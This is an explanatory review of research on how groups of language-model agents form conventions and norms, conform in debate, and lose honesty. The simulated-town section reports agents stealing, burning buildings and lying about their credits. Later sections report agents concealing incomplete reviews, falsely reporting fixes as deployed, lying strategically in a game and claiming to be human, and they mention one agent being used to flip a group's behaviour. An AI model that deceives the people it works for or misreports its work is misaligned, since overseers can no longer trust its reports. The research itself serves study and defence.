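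Customers swapped roles more often than sellers. A seller's work resembles an assistant's, so a customer's agent that offers further help may be returning to its default assistant behaviour rather than copying its partner. But most models playing patients and doctors never swapped, even though a doctor is also a helper. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority protects the roles. A rude seller who never offered help would better distinguish copying from a return to the default, because a customer's agent that copied the seller would become rude, while one returning to its default would become helpful.

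Telling an agent that it represented only the customer did not eliminate echoing in the models most prone to it. Echoing was only slightly less common with step-by-step reasoning before each reply (33%) than without it (38%). Requiring agents to state their role in a separate field before each message worked better, reducing echoing to 9% among GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out the Gemini models, which could not combine this format with their tools, so it remains untested on the model most prone to echoing. The format may work because it puts the role directly before the message it should govern, much as repeating the full description did for the simulated students.

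## How groups of models form shared norms

If a buyer's agent starts acting as the seller, it spoils one negotiation. But in a larger group, an agent can pick up a habit from one partner and pass it to the next, until agents that have never interacted all behave the same way.

Some of these shared habits are conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing or saying something, and members of a group keep to it because they expect the others to. For example, a company's purchasing agents might all quote prices without tax. Prices with tax would work equally well, but an agent that switched on its own would cause confusion. A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group ought or ought not to do. If the agents rebuke a colleague for approving a purchase that nobody else has checked, they have a norm, and they would rebuke it even if the purchase turned out to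 be a bargain. An instruction in the system prompt to get three quotes is a rule from the operator, which applies whether or not the agents agree on it, and even to an agent that works alone.

The difference shows when an agent moves to another group with the same prompt. It will still have the rule about quotes, and it will probably adopt the new group's way of quoting prices after a few misunderstandings. But the other agents' response to an unchecked purchase will depend on what they expect of one another.

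### The naming game

Conventions are easier to study than norms, and the usual model of how they form is the naming game. In this game, a group with no leader has to agree on a name for an object, and no agent can see the whole group. In the simplest version, each agent starts with an empty list of names. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker and hearer meet. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name on its list, both agents delete all their other names; otherwise, the hearer adds it.

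Here is a possible run with four agents.

| Meeting | Speaker and hearer | Name | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | mip (invented) | mip | mip | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | dax (invented) | mip | mip | dax | dax |
| 3 | B to C | mip | mip | mip | dax, mip | dax |
| 4 | C to D | dax | mip | mip | dax | dax |
| 5 | A to D | mip | mip | mip | dax | dax, mip |
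| 6 | B to D | mip | mip | mip | dax | mip |
| 7 | D to C | mip | mip | mip | dax, mip | mip |
| 8 | A to C | mip | mip | mip | mip | mip |

After meeting 4, the group consists of two pairs, each of which has agreed on a different name. The whole group can settle on one name only through meetings between the pairs, and both names are equally likely to be chosen.

People form shared norms in much the same way as models. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of people earned a reward for giving the same name to a face. One name spread to the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could persist when each person could meet only a few others.

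### Two letters and a hidden preference

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the game. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and both members of a pair chose one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and its own score. The prompt described a game against one other player and never mentioned a group.

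Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or either of two versions of Llama 3 agreed on a letter by round 15. That is about 30 meetings per agent if a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the follow-up study. Groups running Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

When the whole alphabet was available, the groups settled on A, which single agents already preferred before their first meeting. But groups also developed preferences that single agents didn't have. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, close enough to half for chance to explain the difference, but groups of the same model favoured M.

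The preference came from how the model responded to its history. After one meeting, an agent almost always kept a letter that had matched and otherwise switched to its partner's, so the choices remained evenly split. The imbalance appeared at the third meeting, when an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time, but an agent with the same history with the letters swapped went back to Q only 45% of the time. Without a bias, the two rates would have been equal. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share choosing M was 56%. Agents then met M and matched on it more often, which strengthened the preference.

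A test of a single agent with an empty memory would miss this, but the researchers found it in a single agent when they gave it invented histories. An operator could run the same test before connecting hundreds of copies, at least when the choice is as simple as one between two letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other letter. With enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched. The share required ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Overturning a letter that groups favoured took more committed agents, while Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

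For most models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed with more time. The low end of the range is worrying for security because an attacker who controlled one agent might be able to change the whole group's behaviour.

### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, though fewer predicted that everyone would end up with the same letter. The models might therefore be reproducing research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code discards an agent's other letters after a match, which makes agreement much easier.

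Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply* (2025) defends discarding names as a standard part of the game. It also reports that every model asked interpreted the game as having only two players. A player who knows the textbook advice for two players will stick to the first letter that matches. If all 24 agents did this rigidly, they would get stuck like the pairs after meeting 4. The advice also doesn't explain why one letter beats another, or why a group would give up a letter that works.

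The reply is convincing on these points, and the follow-up study weakens the objection about discarded names, because its agents drop only their oldest meeting from memory and nearly all of its groups still agree. Barrie and Törnberg's argument is a good reason not to treat the experiment as evidence about how human conventions began. It matters less for predicting what AI agents will do, because deployed agents will have been trained on the same research.

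### How a larger group changes the result

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied what happens as the group grows. Quadir, in an account for City St George's, University of London, gives the range as two agents to a million. Running that many language models would cost far too much, so the researchers replaced each agent with a table of the model's habits. With two words to choose from, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have

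1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different histories. For each history, they extracted the probability that the model would choose either word, and they simulated the game from those probabilities. Checks against groups of real models gave closely similar results.

Researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction could amplify a bias. Single Llama agents preferred "Mexican" to "American", and groups of 24 chose "Mexican" even more consistently. Interaction could also create a bias. GPT-4o agents that were neutral on their own favoured "African" over "White" in groups. It could even reverse a bias. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

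Groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" more often as group size increased: in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. One lucky match can decide the outcome in a group of three, but in a group of a thousand the lucky matches for each word nearly cancel out, so the models' slight preference determines the result. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

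For very large groups, an equation can replace the simulation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ · Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The double sum represents the agents that arrive at history k, and −xₖ represents those that leave it. The equation is deterministic, so under it, groups that start in the same state also end in the same state.

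The equation usually has two resting points, one for agreement on each word. For many pairs, only agreement on the favoured word is an attractor. When both are attractors, groups settle on the favoured word because its basin contains the usual starting point, where no agent remembers anything. For "less" and "more", neither was an attractor in Llama groups, and large Llama groups never agreed on a word.

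The bias is a gap between what single agents choose and what the group settles on. Despite the word "misalignment" in the paper's title, this gap does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values, as Flint and colleagues point out. For example, a group that settles on "gay" in a matching game has not formed an opinion about anyone. In practice, a test with ten agents may not predict what a thousand will do.

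Group size may also have a different effect when agents share opinions instead of matching words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied groups of 20 to 500 agents and measured how the likelihood of an agent adopting an opinion depended on the share of the group that already held it. As groups got larger, the majority's influence stayed level or grew slightly, while the model's own preference tended to matter less. A large group could therefore be at least as likely as a small one to hold an opinion that its members would not choose alone.

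### Five towns with different models

Agents in a naming game have no reason to rebuke each other. Those in *Emergence World*, the simulated town where agents kept diaries and files on every neighbour, had more to disagree about. Each town began with ten agents in roles such as explorer, conflict mediator and risk researcher. An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Agents needed credits to recharge, and could earn them by persuading the others to vote them a grant.

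Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and the law passed if 70% of all agents supported it. Laws could amend the town's constitution, redistribute credits or remove an agent. The agents also had working tools for punching each other, stealing credits and burning buildings, although their instructions described these acts as criminal.

Akkil and colleagues set up five towns that differed only in the models behind the agents. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth mixed two Claude, two GPT, three Gemini and three Grok agents.

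| Town | Alive after 15 days | Violations per 100 actions | Articles added to constitution | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | 15 | 12 |

The mixed town's violation rate is an estimate from the counts and rates of its individual agents.

In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back, and by evening five agents had committed violations. All ten agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents mostly obeyed the law but never voted, and they died out before the end. The Gemini agents all survived amid constant theft and arson.

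The Claude agents committed no crimes. Within a day they had passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Over the whole run, 98% of their votes were in favour, a rate that Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. The voting procedure may have inflated this figure, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its author, so the other three might not have voted even if they objected. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, just under six per proposal, which fits this explanation.

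The Claude town also had the most verified deceptions. In a typical case, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would soon shut down, although records showed it still had some. The agents respected the law, but they had evidently not formed a norm of honesty about money.

### Claude agents in mixed company

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. One of the two Claude agents, Lovely, committed none. The other, Kade, had taken 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora ("You burned 27 buildings. And I'm still here") and then stole credits from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

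Akkil and colleagues call such changes normative drift. They conclude that an agent's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want from it, depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

Kade's case is weak evidence that agents learn norms from their neighbours. Even if Kade had been equally likely to break rules in both towns, the chance of no violations in 1,826 actions would have been about one in four. Kade also stole only from the arsonist, whereas an agent that had learned from its neighbours that theft was acceptable would presumably have stolen from others too. Kade may have been enforcing a norm against arson, though it did so illegally when it could have filed a complaint at the town's police station. Claude agents might retaliate in the same way whoever their neighbours are, but nobody in the Claude town gave them a reason to.

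Grok's behaviour is better evidence that the other models in a town affect how an agent behaves. Its violation rate was 4.6% in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Some of the difference may be due to the agents' roles. The three Grok agents in the mixed town were a scientist, an intelligence specialist and a designer of new capabilities, while the all-Grok town also had a mediator with instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". Grok agents may also have behaved better in the mixed town because fewer of their neighbours retaliated, which would be an effect of their surroundings but not of a shared norm.

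Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report consistent general outcomes, but they published detailed figures for only one run of each. They do not claim that the figures rank the models. The differences between the towns in survival and crime are large enough to take seriously, but differences as small as Claude's increase from 0% to 0.04% are not.

The setting also encouraged crime. The prompt told agents that they could raise their influence by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", and gave punching as an example before adding that violence was illegal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which could be read as a suggestion to play such a character. The threat of death gave agents a motive to steal and to lie about their credits. These features cannot by themselves explain why the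 towns differed, since all five had the same tools and the same threat. But they make the crime rates a poor guide to how agents behave when booking hotels or repairing software.

To separate norms from retaliation, researchers could put one Claude agent in a town with nine scripted neighbours that rob and burn each other but never harm the Claude agent. If it began to steal, it would be following their example. If it stole only in a separate run, after a neighbour had burned down its house, retaliation would be the better explanation.

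Some evidence also comes from outside simulated towns. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that teams of agents working towards a common goal found less ethical but more effective solutions, even when each agent had gone through alignment training.

### From a joke scripture to a code of conduct

A norm can outlast the agents that started it only if newcomers learn it. *TerraLingua* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, studies this in a grid world where agents gather food, reproduce and die after at most 100 time steps. They can leave behind texts called artifacts, which later agents can read, edit or destroy. An agent's memory is a short note to itself, so most of what later generations inherit is in the artifacts.

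Agents often write norms into these artifacts and argue over them. In one run, an agent wrote an artifact ordering everyone to report to a command hub. In later artifacts, agents wrote that agents should pursue their own goals and that mandates were outdated. Another artifact then included a threat to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. The dispute lasted about 190 steps, or nearly two agent lifetimes.

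In another condition, agents could write artifacts but not read them. In logs annotated by a language model, these agents averaged 0.31 altruistic acts each, a marked drop, and 0.12 aggressive acts, the highest rate in any condition. Shared texts therefore seem to help agents cooperate. But populations lasted longer without readable artifacts, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the standard condition. With five runs per condition, the differences in behaviour and survival could each be partly due to chance.

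Cognizant later opened a version of this world to the public and planted in it a satirical scripture with six commandments on how to write web pages that language models would rank highly (Cognizant, *One Week Inside TerraLingua*, 2026). Only eight agents read the original, but their successors copied, debated and extended it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. One sect taught that mentioning mercy raised a page's ranking by 68%. A faction of 675 agents calling themselves Destroyers then destroyed 98.6% of the scripture. The surviving text included a code for treating language models as agents would treat humans: "Tell the truth", "Show your work" and "Respect consent".

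Almost every agent that helped write this code had learned the doctrine from copies, so deleting the original after eight agents had read it would probably have changed nothing. An operator who wanted to stop such a norm would have to find the versions derived from the original, including any that no longer resembled it.

The scripture may have had little influence on the content of the final code. In the telephone-game experiment by Perez and colleagues, texts on many subjects drifted towards what the model tended to write anyway, and advice to be truthful and respect consent is typical of a trained assistant. Cognizant could test this by running a copy of the world without the scripture. If the same code emerged, the models' habits would be the likely source. The company also chose this story as one of the most remarkable of the week. Another planted text, Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat*, had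 only five readers, and Cognizant mentions no movement that grew out of it.

A written code also becomes a norm only if the agents expect honesty from each other and object when they do not get it. Cognizant gives no figures on whether the agents that inherited the code lied less.

### When is a changed norm a fault?

A group's norms can change without anything going wrong. If the purchasing agents begin to expect a supplier's written offer with every request, their company will probably be pleased, although nobody told them to. But if they begin to treat a request for a third quote as an insult to the colleague who found the first two, the new norm overrides the operator's rule, which is a fault even if the agents are polite and every purchase goes through.

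A norm that nobody ordered or prohibited is harder to judge. The Claude agents' tax on inactivity took credits from agents that needed them to stay alive. The group adopted it by a proper vote under a constitution that invited amendments, but agreement within the group does not make a law acceptable to the people responsible for the agents. A better test is whether those people, and anyone else the norm affects, would accept it if they knew about it and its results. By this test, the same norm could be acceptable in a simulation and a serious fault in a company's payroll system.

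A norm or convention can also become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose a group of agents leaves tax out of prices, and a new law requires prices to include it. If a manager corrects only one agent, that agent may revert within a few interactions with the others, because each agent predicts that the others will leave tax out. The experiments with committed minorities suggest correcting many agents at once, or putting the new rule in every agent's prompt.

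Norms can also make a group easier to control. Baronchelli argues that conventions can help agents check one another's work and resolve disagreements, but he also describes how conventions helped agents in OpenAI's evaluations organise an attack on another company. In a small example of useful enforcement from the mixed town, an agent that had received credits in return for its vote publicly rejected the deal, declaring that "the Signal is not for sale", and sent the credits back.

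The Claude town's law on testable claims did not stop agents from making false ones. Some agents took testing so seriously that they spread false claims to see how the others would react. Agents also kept falsely claiming to be poor, even though every agent's prompt showed roughly how many credits its neighbours had.

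## What happens to honesty

The Claude agents in *Emergence World* that falsely claimed to be poor were dishonest in the ordinary sense of being insincere. An agent is sincere if it says what its own evidence supports. In discussions of AI, honesty can also mean accuracy or candour. A group is accurate if its answer is true. An agent is candid if it tells the people responsible for it what they would want to know, whether or not they asked.

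Sincerity, candour and accuracy can each fail while the others hold. Suppose two purchasing agents have to find out whether a supplier can deliver twenty laptops by Friday. If the supplier's website is out of date, both agents may say yes and show their manager the page they relied on, which would be sincere and candid but inaccurate.

In another version, the budget agent finds several complaints about late deliveries but tells its colleague that the supplier looks reliable. It sends the complaints to the manager, and the laptops arrive on time. The group's answer is accurate and the manager knows about the risk, but the agent has been insincere towards its colleague. If both agents instead conclude, sincerely and correctly, that the supplier can deliver, but never mention that they skipped two of the three quotes, they fail only in candour.

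### How agreement loses information

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time:

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

The table shows what happens when some of them copy the first agent instead of working out their own answer.

| Agents that copy the first | Majority is right | All five agree | A unanimous answer is right |
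|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 9% | 88% |
| 1 | 65% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 3 | 60% | 52% | 69% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Once two agents copy a third, the group does no better than a single agent, because their three identical votes always win. Copying also makes agreement more common and less informative, so a manager who could rightly trust unanimous answers in the first row would be badly misled by them in the last.

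Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, observed a similar loss in a panel of seven models from seven companies. The models judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first without seeing each other's votes and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 pieces with readable votes in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

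The lost disagreement had been useful because a close vote meant the verdict was more likely to be wrong. In the blind vote on all 600 pieces, the majority was right 65% of the time when the panel split four to three and 86% of the time otherwise. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some tests on the code. This corrected the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate, but never changed it after any round.

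However, when Shu asked each judge to look again without showing it any other votes, the panel still moved about 80% as far towards unanimity as it did when judges saw the votes. Seeing other votes had more influence on the direction of the changes. When Shu showed the judges invented verdicts, chosen at random, about 90% of the changes went towards the invented majority. The 291 pieces were also easier than the rest, because unreadable votes were more common on contested code.

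Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran a similar check with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when a copy reconsidered alone. Of the answers that did not change, 29% switched to another copy's answer when the copy could see the others' choices. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after full debate, the same as after solitary reconsideration, and the debate used 57% more tokens.

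### Why similar models follow the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a mathematical account of this convergence. They suppose that a model first infers what a question is really about, which they call a concept, and then answers accordingly. The other agents' answers serve as further clues to the concept. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the answers the model has just read, its weight for concept θ is

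P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

Suppose the first two terms favour the right concept over a mistaken one by 20 to 1, and each wrong answer is twice as likely under the mistaken concept. Four wrong answers multiply the odds for the mistaken concept by 16, so the right one is still more likely. A fifth raises the factor to 32, which makes the mistaken concept more likely. This calculation treats each answer as independent evidence, although five copies of one model may have made the same mistake for the same reason.

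Estornell and Liu prove that in a debate between copies of a model, the chance that a round changes the leading concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Using different models may not solve this, since they could have learned the same misconception from similar training data. The first result describes very large groups and does not give the probability for a group of five. Both results assume that the question and the other answers affect a model only through the concept it infers, which is a considerable simplification.

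*Debate or Vote* (2025) treats debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. If an agent has a 60% chance of being right, reading the others' answers may raise or lower that chance, but on average it stays at 60%. On seven benchmarks, a majority vote without debate did about as well as debate in most cases.

Training may add social pressure to this statistical effect. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of the conformity to training on human ratings, which rewards agreeable answers and discourages confrontation. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others whether or not they are right. This may be why some GPT models in Ko and Geiping's debates came to support proposals they had been instructed to oppose. But under Estornell and Liu's account, a model would follow a majority even without sycophancy, simply by treating the other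 answers as evidence.

### When debate improves accuracy

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* reported that once a model is confident in a wrong answer, it cannot find new ideas by reflecting on the answer, and proposed debate between models as the remedy. Later comparisons were less favourable. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods with a single agent.

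Debate usually helps only if at least one agent in the group has the right answer. Hao and colleagues chose the four answers that a copy of GPT-4o saw. It answered correctly 6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. One correct agent therefore made little difference when the other three agreed on a different answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that debates between three agents were more accurate than debates between two, and that adding a judge helped pairs.

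Debate has more to offer when the agents know different things. In a hidden-profile task, each agent has private clues, and only the combined clues reveal the answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied such tasks with a model of when a correct minority can win. An agent that disagrees with the majority repeats the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that hear open disagreement may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this leads them to the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of correct agents by

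1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The correct minority grows only if this is above 1, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% in the next round if agents conceal their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they conceal it 70% of the time.

In tests of nine models, discussion's advantage over voting shrank as concealment rose relative to this threshold. Telling agents to value cohesion made them conceal more. Forcing them to always repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the advantage, which is good evidence that concealment caused the loss. But forbidding concealment helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

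Surprisingly, reasoning before each answer reduced the benefit of discussion. Reasoning models concealed less, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared clues that supported their own choice. The predicted pattern appeared on two of three further benchmarks. On the third, reconsidering led agents away from the right answer on balance, so more open disagreement could not be expected to help.

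A reliable outside check can matter more than how the agents discuss. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents divided the work through a shared database, but a computer checked every proof, so they could not get a faulty step accepted by agreeing on it. Most questions have no such checker. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that open-ended questions have no reference answer for a discussion to converge on, and that even on checkable questions a group may follow whichever member sounds most confident.

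### What agents say in public and in private

An agent that repeats a majority's answer may have changed its mind or only what it says. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside four models for the difference. They asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" After the agent answered correctly, three scripted partners gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. It switched to the partners' answer 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

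Ni and Zou then estimated from the model's activations which words it was close to producing. They checked whether the original middle step, Spain, was among the top 100 of these words more often than an unrelated entity. Among agents that had given in, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 to 24 points for two other models and 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The highest figure comes from only about 50 agents, because that model rarely gave in.

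This does not prove that the agents still believed their first answer, because the same activations also represented the middle step behind the partners' answer. Ni and Zou describe what they found as a represented premise, not a belief. Even so, counting every agent that gives in as persuaded would overstate how much a debate had convinced the agents.

Ni and Zou also found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when its own earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. An operator could therefore ask agents to record their answers before a discussion and keep those answers in view, although this could also make an agent more likely to stick with a wrong answer.

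*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mismatch. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs one or three of them were planted agents told to keep asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its own answer. Without planted agents, 0.6% of those asked ended with the false answer. This rose to 44.8% with one planted agent and 60.5% with three.

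With three planted agents, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Most of the time they hedged or ignored the claim. Agents that still gave the true answer privately rejected the false one publicly in only 61.9% of turns. Someone reading the public discussion would have greatly underestimated how far the false answer had spread.

The private query mentioned the discussion, so some agents might only have been reporting what others had said, but the false answers persisted when Huang and colleagues asked for the agents' own views. These results may differ from Ni and Zou's partly because Ni and Zou's agents had to complete a sentence with an answer, whereas agents in an open discussion could stay vague. Ni and Zou's agents also faced a unanimous group, while Huang and colleagues' agents faced a persistent minority. In people, majorities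 tend to change what others say, while minorities tend to influence private opinions.

Agents can also misjudge what their partners think. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents decide privately, read each other's ambiguous public signals, then announce a decision and guess the group's private view. They may settle on a decision the group did not privately support, as people do when each wrongly assumes everyone else approves of a rule.

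In these experiments, judging an agent's sincerity requires estimating what it thinks. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids that problem by giving one agent the true values of squares on a grid to report to a second agent, which chose its squares first. Of the first agent's 128 reports, 72 were false. The false reports usually gave a 1 as a 2 or a 2 as a 1, and the second agent picked the overrated squares, which left better ones for the first. These reports helped the first agent and contradicted information it had just received, so they come much closer to ordinary lying than a vote for the majority does. But the game rewarded misleading the other player, which most shared tasks do not.

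### Claiming to be human

Models in conversation also make false statements about themselves. In a conversation that aryaj recorded, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been the human all along. aryaj then gave the transcript back to the model and asked, "so you were a human all along?" It said yes, although the setup had described two AI instances. When aryaj told it to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said it was Claude.

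The claim was insincere by the definition used here, because the model's own evidence contradicted it. It is less clear whether the claim was a lie. A liar says something false to make someone else believe it, usually for some benefit. This model gained nothing obvious and dropped the claim at the first direct question. It may have been role-playing, but nobody had asked it to. The opening message contained only a statement that there were no constraints and a question about what the model would like to explore.

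The model may have just continued the text in front of it. Its announcement began with the label that marks a person's turn in Claude's conversations, and the most likely text after that label is something a person would write. In its next message, the copy wrote as if its partner had claimed to be human. aryaj then worded the first question as if the claim were true, and the model answered accordingly.

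This is the most plausible of the three explanations, but it rests on one conversation. Researchers could test it by giving the transcript to many fresh copies of the model and varying only the question. If the answers followed the assumption built into each question, the model would be continuing that assumption. A model that was keeping up a lie or a role should give the same account more often.

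*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) supports the idea of continuation with evidence from a model that gave inconsistent accounts of itself under different framings. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it described an AI's day in about half the entries and a human's day in the rest. The paper argues that a model's "I" "gets filled in by whatever the context makes likely". If so, the correct reply to aryaj's direct question might also be a continuation, since assistants in training data normally say they are assistants. The reply shows that the right question can produce the true answer, but it doesn't show that the model knew the truth throughout.

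A conversation partner can also lead a model to invent experiences. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), a reasoning model invented experiences of its own in about 40% of turns when a user described something personal and asked for something similar in return. The rate was close to zero without such a request, and an instruction could remove the behaviour. Two models talking to each other, rather than to users, might also answer one invented memory with another, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. In the conversation about climbing, one copy of GPT-5.2 plainly said that it did not climb.

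### Reports of unfinished work

There is even less evidence on candour between agents. Most studies of false reports involve one agent and a person. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, for example, agents in a live test sometimes reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise, but people had started most of the agents' actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that very little is known about how agents behave with other agents in complex, real-world settings. Individual incidents can be serious, as in July 2026, when agents did not alert people to what other agents were doing, but they do not show how often such failures happen.

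The most relevant experiment is in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues. They asked agents to review sets of files, then checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Across twelve models, agents still missed at least one file in 68% of reviews, and in 80% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap.

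In 1,200 further runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the main agent to delegate work to subagents or prohibited it. Delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But among delegated reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% hid the gap, depending on the model. This share was higher than without delegation for the Claude models, and at or near 100% either way for the GPT models.

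The rate for Claude may have risen because delegation changed which reviews were left incomplete, not because it made the agents less candid. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those still incomplete may have been the ones where a gap was hardest to notice. The tasks were designed to be demanding, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work.

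The results also don't show where the information was lost. A subagent might have reported reading a file it never opened, or the main agent might have left out a gap that the subagent disclosed. If subagents disclosed half of their gaps and the main agent passed on half of those disclosures, the person would hear about only a quarter of the gaps. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". To locate the loss, researchers could compare each subagent's report with the files it opened, and the main agent's report with the subagents' reports.

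A false report can mislead the next agent even when much of it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the check had examined the version running before the fix. An agent taking over the work might have had only this report to go on, and so no reason to deploy the fix.

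Some systems therefore treat another agent's report as a claim to check. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) lists "false completion" among the faults its multi-agent system must handle, because the system can observe the status a worker reports but not whether it is true. The list has a separate entry for workers that keep reporting success while ignoring problems found by validation. Checks can catch such a worker, but the system also needs a way to stop or replace it.

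## Language drift when agents are trained together

A manager can check an agent's report against the files the agent opened only if the words in the report have their usual meanings. In self-play training, a program lets agents interact and updates their weights based on rewards for the results. This can cause language drift, which is a change in the agents' grammar, the meanings of their words, or both.

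### A game with more than one right answer

In the Lewis signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a speaker sees something that a listener cannot see and sends a signal. The listener acts on the signal, and both earn a reward if the action fits what the speaker saw. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, traces a family of experiments to this game. These experiments study emergent communication, the signalling systems that agents develop because communicating earns reward. In a typical experiment, the speaker sees a picture of a pencil and the listener has to pick it out from several pictures.

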